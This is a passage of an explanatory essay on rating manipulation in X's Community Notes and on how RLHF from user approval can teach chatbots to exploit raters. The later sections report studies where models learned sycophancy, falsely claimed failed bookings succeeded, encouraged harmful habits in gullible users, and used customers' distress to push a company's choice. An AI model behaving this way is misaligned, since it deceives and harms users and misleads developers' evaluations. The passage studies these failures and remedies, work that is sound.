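A "not helpful" vote can sometimes raise a note's score. Suppose ten contributors with a viewpoint of −0.5 all rate a note "helpful". With penalties scaled to the number of ratings, as in the table, the note's quality is 0.28, because the formula attributes much of the support to a shared viewpoint. Then a contributor further out on the same side, at −1, rates it "not helpful". If the ten contributors liked the note because it matched their views, this person should have liked it even more. The note's estimated viewpoint therefore moves from −0.69 to almost zero, and the formula now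 attributes the ten favourable ratings to quality, which rises to 0.50. A "helpful" vote from the same person would have raised it only to 0.32.

Selvam and colleagues call this behaviour arguably undesirable. It happens only when the existing raters have similar viewpoints and the new rater is more extreme in the same direction. X would not display the note in this example, because it also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side.

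### Asking a sample of contributors

The attack relies on contributors being able to choose which notes they rate. If only a random 1% of contributors could rate a given note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts to get the same number of votes on it. Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note without such a limit costs about $30, mostly for the phone numbers that X requires. The limit would raise that to about $3,000.

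X uses a milder version that still lets everyone vote. Some ratings come from contributors who happened to see a note or went looking for it, and others come from contributors X asked to rate it. X calculates the quality score a second time using only the ratings it asked for, and does not display the note if the two scores differ too much. The hundredfold increase is a calculation for a 1% sample and does not measure how well X's check works.

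X has other safeguards. It looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways, and can drop their ratings. It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low has to collect more ratings. Contributors can attach reasons to their ratings, and a note that attracts many complaints, for example about missing sources, needs a score of 0.50.

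The 10.7% figure does not account for these safeguards, because Selvam and colleagues tested only the core formula. The similarity check could detect a group that used the same accounts on many notes. The requirement for "helpful" ratings from both sides would hardly slow the attack, since the accounts already appear to come from both sides. The study also left out what happens after X displays a note, when more contributors see it and may vote it down. But the researchers searched for the best extra ratings one at a time, so a cleverer attacker might need fewer.

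X publishes its code, and it publishes its ratings data after a 48-hour delay. This helps attackers work out how the system assesses their accounts, but it has also allowed outside researchers to find the weakness and propose a fix.

### When a minority votes notes down

Sampling gives less protection against someone who controls a sizeable share of all contributors, because their accounts will appear in the sample too. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated this case by feeding artificial ratings into X's published code. They knew the true quality and viewpoint of every simulated note, so they could count how many good notes the system withheld. A note counted as good if its true quality was above 0.4 and its true viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5.

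When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the system withheld only 1.3% of the good ones. In a simulation with 10,750 raters, 20,000 notes and ratings as sparse as on X, it withheld roughly 30% to 40% of the good notes, even though every rater was honest and there were no opposing camps. (Elsewhere the paper reports more than 40%.) When raters differed greatly in leniency, the system withheld more than 80%. Much of the loss of good notes under bridging may therefore come from having too few ratings to separate a note's quality from raters' leniency and viewpoint.

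Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who voted down notes that deserved to be displayed. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system displayed only bad notes. In another test, the bad raters targeted only good notes with one viewpoint. About 20% of raters could suppress all of those notes while leaving the others almost unaffected. As few as 5% could suppress nine tenths of the targeted notes under the least favourable combination of how polarised raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

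X tries to exclude unreliable raters by removing those whose ratings match the final outcome less than two thirds of the time. In the simulation, this filter removed most bad raters as long as there were few of them. When they made up more than about 12% of raters, they changed the outcomes their ratings were checked against, so their ratings began to look accurate.

X had about 1.15 million raters in the June 2025 data, so 5% would be about 58,000 people and 20% about 230,000. An attacker would struggle to gather that many. But the simulation spread ratings across notes largely at random, while a real group could suppress a few chosen notes with far fewer accounts by concentrating its ratings on them.

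The news site Indicator found a possible example in the 2024 UK election. Five accounts had worked together against notes on 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts, and an unusually high proportion of the notes lost their Helpful status. Indicator could not establish who ran the five accounts. It also found that their objections were sometimes correct and did not always succeed.

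The five accounts also wrote their own notes, sometimes with identical wording, saying that the posts needed no correction. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), X does not give Helpful status to such notes, so readers would never have seen them. The notes could still have persuaded other contributors to vote against the corrective ones.

The evidence that the five accounts coordinated is stronger than the evidence that their coordination worked. Notes on prominent politicians' posts attract opposition from many people, so some would have lost their status without these accounts. A researcher could measure the accounts' effect by rerunning X's published code without their votes and counting how many notes would have stayed up.

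Organisers can also recruit real users openly. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note "not helpful". The note had reached Helpful status within about three hours and lost it about a day later. Reporters found at least twenty other appeals by this channel and a second one. Some people who responded may sincerely have disliked the notes, which makes them harder to exclude than fake accounts.

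### Why displayed notes disappear

X keeps rescoring notes after displaying them. Chuai and colleagues studied 437,396 notes written up to mid-2024, of which X had displayed 43,782. It later withdrew 13,202 of these, or 30.2%. X was more likely to withdraw notes about politics and health, and notes on posts by influential accounts.

Displaying a note immediately increased the number of ratings it received by 39% on average. Most of the new ratings were favourable, but raters became more divided. Contributors with rating histories similar to the note writer's became more positive, while those with opposing histories became more negative. The division was greatest for notes that later disappeared.

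Chuai and colleagues reran the scoring code without the ratings that these opponents gave after the note appeared. Scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. The researchers conclude that notes disappear mainly because of polarised or strategic rating, and less because they are poor.

This conclusion goes further than the test supports. A system that requires approval from opposing camps will give a disputed note a higher score if one camp's objections are removed. The test shows that opponents helped to bring the notes down, but not whether they were wrong to do so. The favourable majority does not show that they were wrong either, because bridging exists to stop a majority from deciding alone. Better evidence for bias is that opponents became more negative even towards notes that linked to high-quality websites. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate partisan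 disagreement from coordinated manipulation.

### The cost in missing and late notes

Some of the notes that fail are wrong or unnecessary, and many have too few ratings, so the 7.9% pass rate doesn't measure how many accurate notes bridging withholds. Truong and colleagues cite a more direct estimate, that X never showed users an accurate note on 74% of the misleading posts for which someone had written one. They also cite an average delay of 26 hours for the notes X published.

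Delay matters because posts spread fastest when they are new. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a note attached within 12 hours reduces reposts by about 50%, but one attached after about 48 hours reduces them by less than 10%. An accurate note that wins broad approval on the third day has therefore lost most of its effect on reposts.

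Low pass rates may also discourage note writers. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024, and warns that writers whose notes rarely appear may stop contributing. Truong and colleagues cite figures consistent with this. Among writers who started in early 2023, 63% were still active six months after their first note, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. Other changes on X could also have led writers to leave.

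X could display more notes by lowering the threshold, but this would make the attack by Selvam and colleagues easier. Requiring more ratings would make the attack harder but delay accurate notes. As long as every rating counts equally, displaying more accurate notes sooner conflicts with resisting the attack.

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, try to reduce the conflict by giving some contributors more influence. Their formula multiplies the note's quality by a number ρ_u for each contributor:

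predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u × f_n

ρ_u is high if the contributor's ratings follow notes' quality closely once the formula has allowed for leniency and viewpoint. This differs from the method of Dawid and Skene, which would also reward a partisan for reliably agreeing with a partisan majority. On 45 million ratings from before the 2024 US election, the new formula needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the old one on widely rated notes. It also reduced the effect of simulated coordinated attacks. A patient attacker could still earn influence first and misuse it later, as with the trusted spam reporters.

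"Accuracy" here means agreement with the score a note gets once many people have rated it, because there is no independent record of which notes are good. If that final score is biased against one camp, the faster method will reproduce the bias sooner.

Rewarding contributors for agreeing with the outcome can also reduce the diversity that bridging depends on. In September 2022 X began deciding who could write notes partly by whether their past ratings matched notes' final status. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after 1 October that year. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those raters' average distance from a viewpoint score of zero fell from 0.52 to 0.41. They interpret this as contributors voting with the expected majority to protect their standing. However, *Fact-check?* records that X revised its rating form on 3 October 2022,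 which may explain part of the change.

If this interpretation is right, the score may come to reflect a consensus that contributors have learned to predict. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging contributors by how consistent they are, given their leniency and viewpoint, so that someone who regularly disagrees with the majority can keep full influence. In their tests, this approach predicted unseen ratings better than X's own method.

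Whether the drawbacks of bridging are acceptable depends partly on what happens when people do not agree. On X, the post stays up without a note, which is tolerable for a minor exaggeration but bad for a dangerous health claim. A mail filter has no neutral option. If the six people who reported the newsletter and the four who wanted it belonged to opposing camps, they would not agree on whether it was spam, but the filter would still have to put it in either the inbox or the spam folder.

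### Bridging as a training goal for language models

Chatbots also have to give an answer even when their users disagree. A developer could still use bridging to choose between answers, by rewarding those that raters from different camps all find acceptable. The answer about college grants that briefly mentioned the Pell Grant might do well under this rule, since neither group of students strongly disliked it.

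*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes this for language models that write notes, under the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback". A reward model would predict how different types of contributors would rate a draft note. The developer would calculate the draft's quality score from those predicted ratings and train the language model to write notes that score highly. The proposal is a research agenda and gives no results from a model trained this way.

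Predicted ratings are necessary because the Community Notes formula needs many people to rate the same item, and a new draft has no ratings. Ordinary chatbot data would also have too few. Even the datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied had far too few judgements per pair of answers to compare two camps' opinions of one answer.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), researchers tested how an existing language model performs under bridging by submitting its notes to X, where human contributors rated them as usual. Of the model's notes, 13.07% reached Helpful status, against 18.02% of the human notes in the comparison. The model still had a higher success rate than 84.7% of individual human writers. The comparison may understate the quality of the model's notes, because they arrived later and so collected fewer ratings, which the scoring system penalises. The test shows that a model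 can write notes that opposing camps accept, but it doesn't show what training on a bridging score would add.

Some developers have instead changed whose preferences they train on. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares models trained on all the raters in the PRISM dataset with models trained on feedback from a panel chosen to represent the population. The strict version of the panel method ranked first overall, and its Bradley-Terry score implies it would beat the model trained on all raters in about 61% of comparisons. A representative panel resembles X's use of solicited ratings, because people cannot gain influence just by volunteering more often. But it does not require agreement between camps, so a majority on the panel can still outvote everyone else.

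A developer using bridging would also have to decide which disagreements an answer should bridge. X uses a single viewpoint number per person because the largest disagreement among its contributors is usually political. Selvam and colleagues warn that with additional numbers, the formula might require agreement between people who differ in their taste in humour or writing style. Chatbot developers could face this problem even with a single number. Raters often disagree about length, so the formula might sort them into those who like long answers and those who like short ones. Training would then favour answers of medium length, although a personalised model could easily have given each group the length it wanted.

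## Models that learn to exploit their raters

People can approve of an answer that is bad for them, because it flatters them or because they can't see that it is wrong. Training a chatbot on ratings makes it more likely to give the answers people approve of, even when other answers would help them more. One common result is sycophancy, in which the chatbot agrees with users or praises them instead of giving accurate answers or sound advice.

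A chatbot can become sycophantic without anyone intending it, even if every rater is honest. Spammers also adapt to what a filter lets through, but they do it on purpose.

### How training turns a slight bias into a strong one

The usual training objective combines the reward model's score r with a penalty for straying from the starting model:

maximise: average r(y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the starting model's probability. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two models are:

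KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

It is zero when the models behave identically. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training pushes harder towards high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the exact solution, which real training only approximates:

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The starting model agrees 20% of the time and otherwise corrects the user, and 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer. With that majority, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the agreeing answer a reward about 0.4 points higher, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. The trained model then agrees 27% of the time if β is 1, 65% if β is 5 and 94% if β is 10.

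Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They took quiz questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply, and instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample made agreement more common on those prompts but less common on the rest, so optimising for approval doesn't always increase flattery. Because the model was instructed to write both kinds of answer, these percentages do not show how often chatbots flatter real users.

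### What the penalty prevents

The penalty discourages answers that the starting model would almost never give, such as nonsense that the reward model overrates. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty limits the damage from a faulty score without correcting the score. In the Sydney example, agreement still rose from 20% to 27% under even the strongest of the three penalties.

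It also gives little protection against bad habits the starting model already has. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, finds that a model can settle on a few shortcuts with little penalty if the starting model already used them. Agreement could be one of these shortcuts, since the starting model in the example already agrees one time in five.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses when a penalty for moving away from the starting model is enough to prevent this exploitation. It treats the score as true benefit plus an error. If very large errors are sufficiently rare, errors are unrelated to benefit, and benefit has no upper limit, loosening the penalty can raise true benefit without limit. If the errors are "heavy-tailed" (enormous ones are not rare enough), a model can earn a huge score while staying close to the starting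 model and doing no more good than it.

For example, suppose the starting model gives some odd answer once in a million times and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points. A model that gives that answer once in a thousand times gains about 10 points on average, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.006. Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two public reward models. However, they doubt that errors are unrelated to benefit in practice. Sycophancy is a clear case where the two are related, because agreeing with the user is scored too highly precisely when the user is wrong.

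### Why removing bad raters does not help

An operator can remove a spammer's fake accounts, but a chatbot may learn to flatter users from honest raters alone. If most honest raters slightly prefer reassurance to correction, so does the median rater, and weighting raters by agreement would reduce the influence of the few who prefer correction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that checks based on agreement between raters may not remove biases that come from shared working conditions.

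Shapira and colleagues suggest that such a bias may arise because raters find answers that agree with the user more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, training should produce more flattery when users rate answers to their own questions than when independent raters do. The researchers do not test this conjecture. Bridging cannot correct the bias in private conversations, because the user is normally the only person who rates the answer.

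### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far a model can learn to exploit its raters. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they retrained the model with the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as negative ones, then collected new conversations.

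| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Users want encouragement for a harmful habit | To encourage it, including theft and drug use |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but users can't see the error | To claim success or talk users out of booking |
| Advice | Users are unsure whether to try something risky | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Users reveal their views in a question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

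The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers also found it in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. So the researchers mixed "gameable" users, who approved of harmful encouragement, with others who did not. Each user had a short profile, which described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

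A model can learn to exploit its raters even when only a small minority are gameable. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and harmful encouragement gains one point of approval from each of them but loses one from anyone else. Encouraging everyone would lower average approval by 0.96 points, while encouraging only the gameable users would raise it by 0.02. That gain is small, but no other users' ratings oppose it, just as no votes oppose an attacker who chooses a subject that nobody else asks about.

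The model could learn to target gameable users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. When favourite colour was the only difference between the groups, it learned to treat users who liked red as gameable and those who liked blue as not. When the users' opening messages and profiles were identical, it had to rely on their later replies and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. Half the users in these extra tests were gameable, so the results don't show whether the model could find a 2% minority from such weak cues.

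Adding ordinary safety data to each training round did little to prevent the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem had gone away. Even without the added data, those tests had barely detected the harmful models. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores were the same as before training.

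The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was consistently the best. In the booking setting, the model trained on filtered data stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged users from booking, for example by questioning their choice of destination. The judge often failed to flag this, although its input included the failed booking and it was instructed to look for deception.

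These experiments show that manipulation can emerge, but not how often it would with real people. The booking tool always failed, and users who took harmful advice had good experiences afterwards, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The researchers' prompts also set the simulated users' preferences. But the 2% result makes manipulation more plausible with real people, because only a few of them would need to reward harmful answers in a recognisable way.

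### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version of the problem reached the public six months later. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer training data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user feedback had probably made the model more sycophantic, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI published no comparison of models trained with and without the clicks, so outsiders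 cannot tell how much the clicks contributed.

The model passed OpenAI's automated pre-launch tests, none of which measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried it also seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so a model trained to earn approval could do well because it was sycophantic. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

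OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

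In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs-up clicks as a reward. In the longer post, it called the signal "often useful", since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta researchers provided the closest check on the simulations by trying a similar signal in live tests. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The researchers then trained chatbots to score well on helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and compared them in live tests with at least a million prompts each.

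| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version trained with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still writing. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and their safety scores fell. These changes occurred even though training included a KL penalty.

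Han and colleagues say in their summary that the method maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in helpfulness. They acknowledge the trade-off elsewhere and prefer the smaller weight. They also found that the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals.

The study found no targeted manipulation of the kind seen in the simulations, but it was not designed to look for it. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be especially open to a warm tone. The increase could mean that the chatbot served these users better or that it had learned to win their approval, and a count of hearts can't distinguish the two.

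### What personalisation changes

A paid rater usually judges answers to somebody else's question, so the model has no information about the person who will rate its answer. Williams and colleagues point out that the model can then learn to exploit only weaknesses that raters share. With user feedback, the rater is also the person in the conversation, so the model can adapt to that person even if the same weights serve all users.

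A separate reward model for each user could make this worse. Suppose 20% of users prefer agreement to correction 90% of the time, while the other 80% prefer it only 40% of the time. Across all users, agreement wins half the comparisons, so a pooled reward model would score agreement and correction equally. A chatbot that agreed with false claims 20% of the time before training would still do so afterwards. With personal reward models and β = 1, it would agree 69% of the time with the first group and 14% of the time with the second. Most users would get more honest answers, but the chatbot would flatter the first group much more often.

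The same method could learn harmless preferences, such as a liking for short answers, but it cannot distinguish them from exploitable weaknesses using clicks alone. OpenAI's short post offered more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities, as part of its response to the GPT-4o problem. Like written instructions, a tone that users choose themselves carries less risk than one the model infers from their approval.

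Most experiments on personalisation have added information about the user to the input of an already trained model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that profiles built from past conversations were associated with more agreement in several models, but not in Llama 4 Scout. It also found that user context did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1. Similarly, OpenAI said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a general increase.

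Flattery also takes several forms that may not increase together, so a model can become warmer towards a user without becoming less honest. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), personalisation made most of the nine models more emotionally supportive when they gave open-ended advice, but less likely to accept the user's view of the problem. When users asked who was to blame in a dispute, personalisation made the models more supportive but did not systematically change their verdicts.

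These studies do not compare pooled with personalised training, so they can't show whether personal reward models would make flattery worse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a control that would suit such a comparison. It tests a model with no profile, with the user's own profile and with the profile of a very different person. If the other person's profile increases flattery as much as the user's own, the model is reacting to profiles in general rather than to that user's weak points.

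### Delayed ratings

One proposed remedy is to ask users for a rating later, when they know how things turned out. A traveller might give a chatbot a high rating when it claims to have booked her flight, but she would rate it lower after learning at the airport that she has no ticket.

Little evidence supports delayed ratings. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction but reported no experiment in either post. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals are harder to predict from individual answers. A user who returns after a month may have received hundreds of answers, and it's unclear which of them brought the user back.

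Continued use is a poor substitute for a later judgement. At Meta, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of answers that a new user marked with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. Rewarding continued use might therefore encourage the same cheerful tone, or dependence on the chatbot.

A delay also gives the chatbot more time to influence the later rating. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm was not much greater than with one or two turns. They expect manipulation over long conversations to become more effective as training methods improve. Delayed ratings should help most when the user will learn the facts from a source other than the chatbot, as the traveller does.

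### Limits on what a model may adapt

A developer could let users' feedback change the tone and length of answers but not what the chatbot says is true or safe. This limit has to apply to the answers because hiding sensitive parts of a user's profile would not be enough. In the simulations, the model could use a user's favourite colour or replies to tell whether their feedback could be gamed.

Shapira and colleagues derive one such limit. They subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief:

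corrected r = r − λ

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the Sydney example, a λ of about 0.4 cancels the lead and returns agreement to 20%. Training then adds no flattery, but it doesn't remove the flattery already in the starting model.

The paper proves that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing an increase in sycophancy, but does not test it. It cites an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement score reduced flattery. The developer needs a reliable way to detect both agreement and false beliefs, and the model may learn to exploit any mistakes the detector makes. The penalty also has no clear use when a user asks for support in a decision that has no right answer.

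Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when an answer also scores highly on helpfulness. This should stop a needless "bye" from earning a reward, although they left testing this to future work. The method would fail wherever the helpfulness score has the same bias as the hearts.

### Audits that do not rely on approval

Auditors can detect flattery only if they measure something other than the approval used in training. They also have to examine vulnerable users separately. If a chatbot harms 2% of users and treats the rest well, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about 20 harmful ones, which would barely change the average score.

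Auditors can give a chatbot matched pairs of messages that differ only in what the user reveals. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models this way as customer-service assistants. In one test, an airline's assistant advised a customer short of money on whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without further instructions, it recommended the refund every time. When the airline secretly told it to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's tight finances as a reason to accept it.

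Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's choice. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted it in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve models used the customer's distress or money troubles to promote it. Instructions caused this behaviour, not training on user feedback, so the study doesn't replicate the work on simulated users. But it shows that many current models can exploit a weakness that a user mentions, and that auditors can measure this without access to the training data.

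Detecting manipulation in a single conversation is harder. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that recognised exploitative replies with 79% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Language models without this training averaged at most 62%, which may help explain why a judge model missed subtle manipulation in the booking setting. The trained detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from their training data. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 20 of them exploitative, a detector that was right 79% of the time on both exploitative and harmless conversations would catch about 16 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 206 others.

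Another audit, *OP-Bench* (2026), tests whether assistants with memory accept a user's false statements, endorse exaggerated values or confirm "memories" they never stored. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends tests that Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro. It measures changes in people's beliefs and behaviour in conversations about public policy, finance and health, with participants from the United States, Britain and India. Some of the participants' decisions had real stakes. Such experiments cost more than counting clicks, but they can show that a chatbot has misled people who were pleased with its answers.
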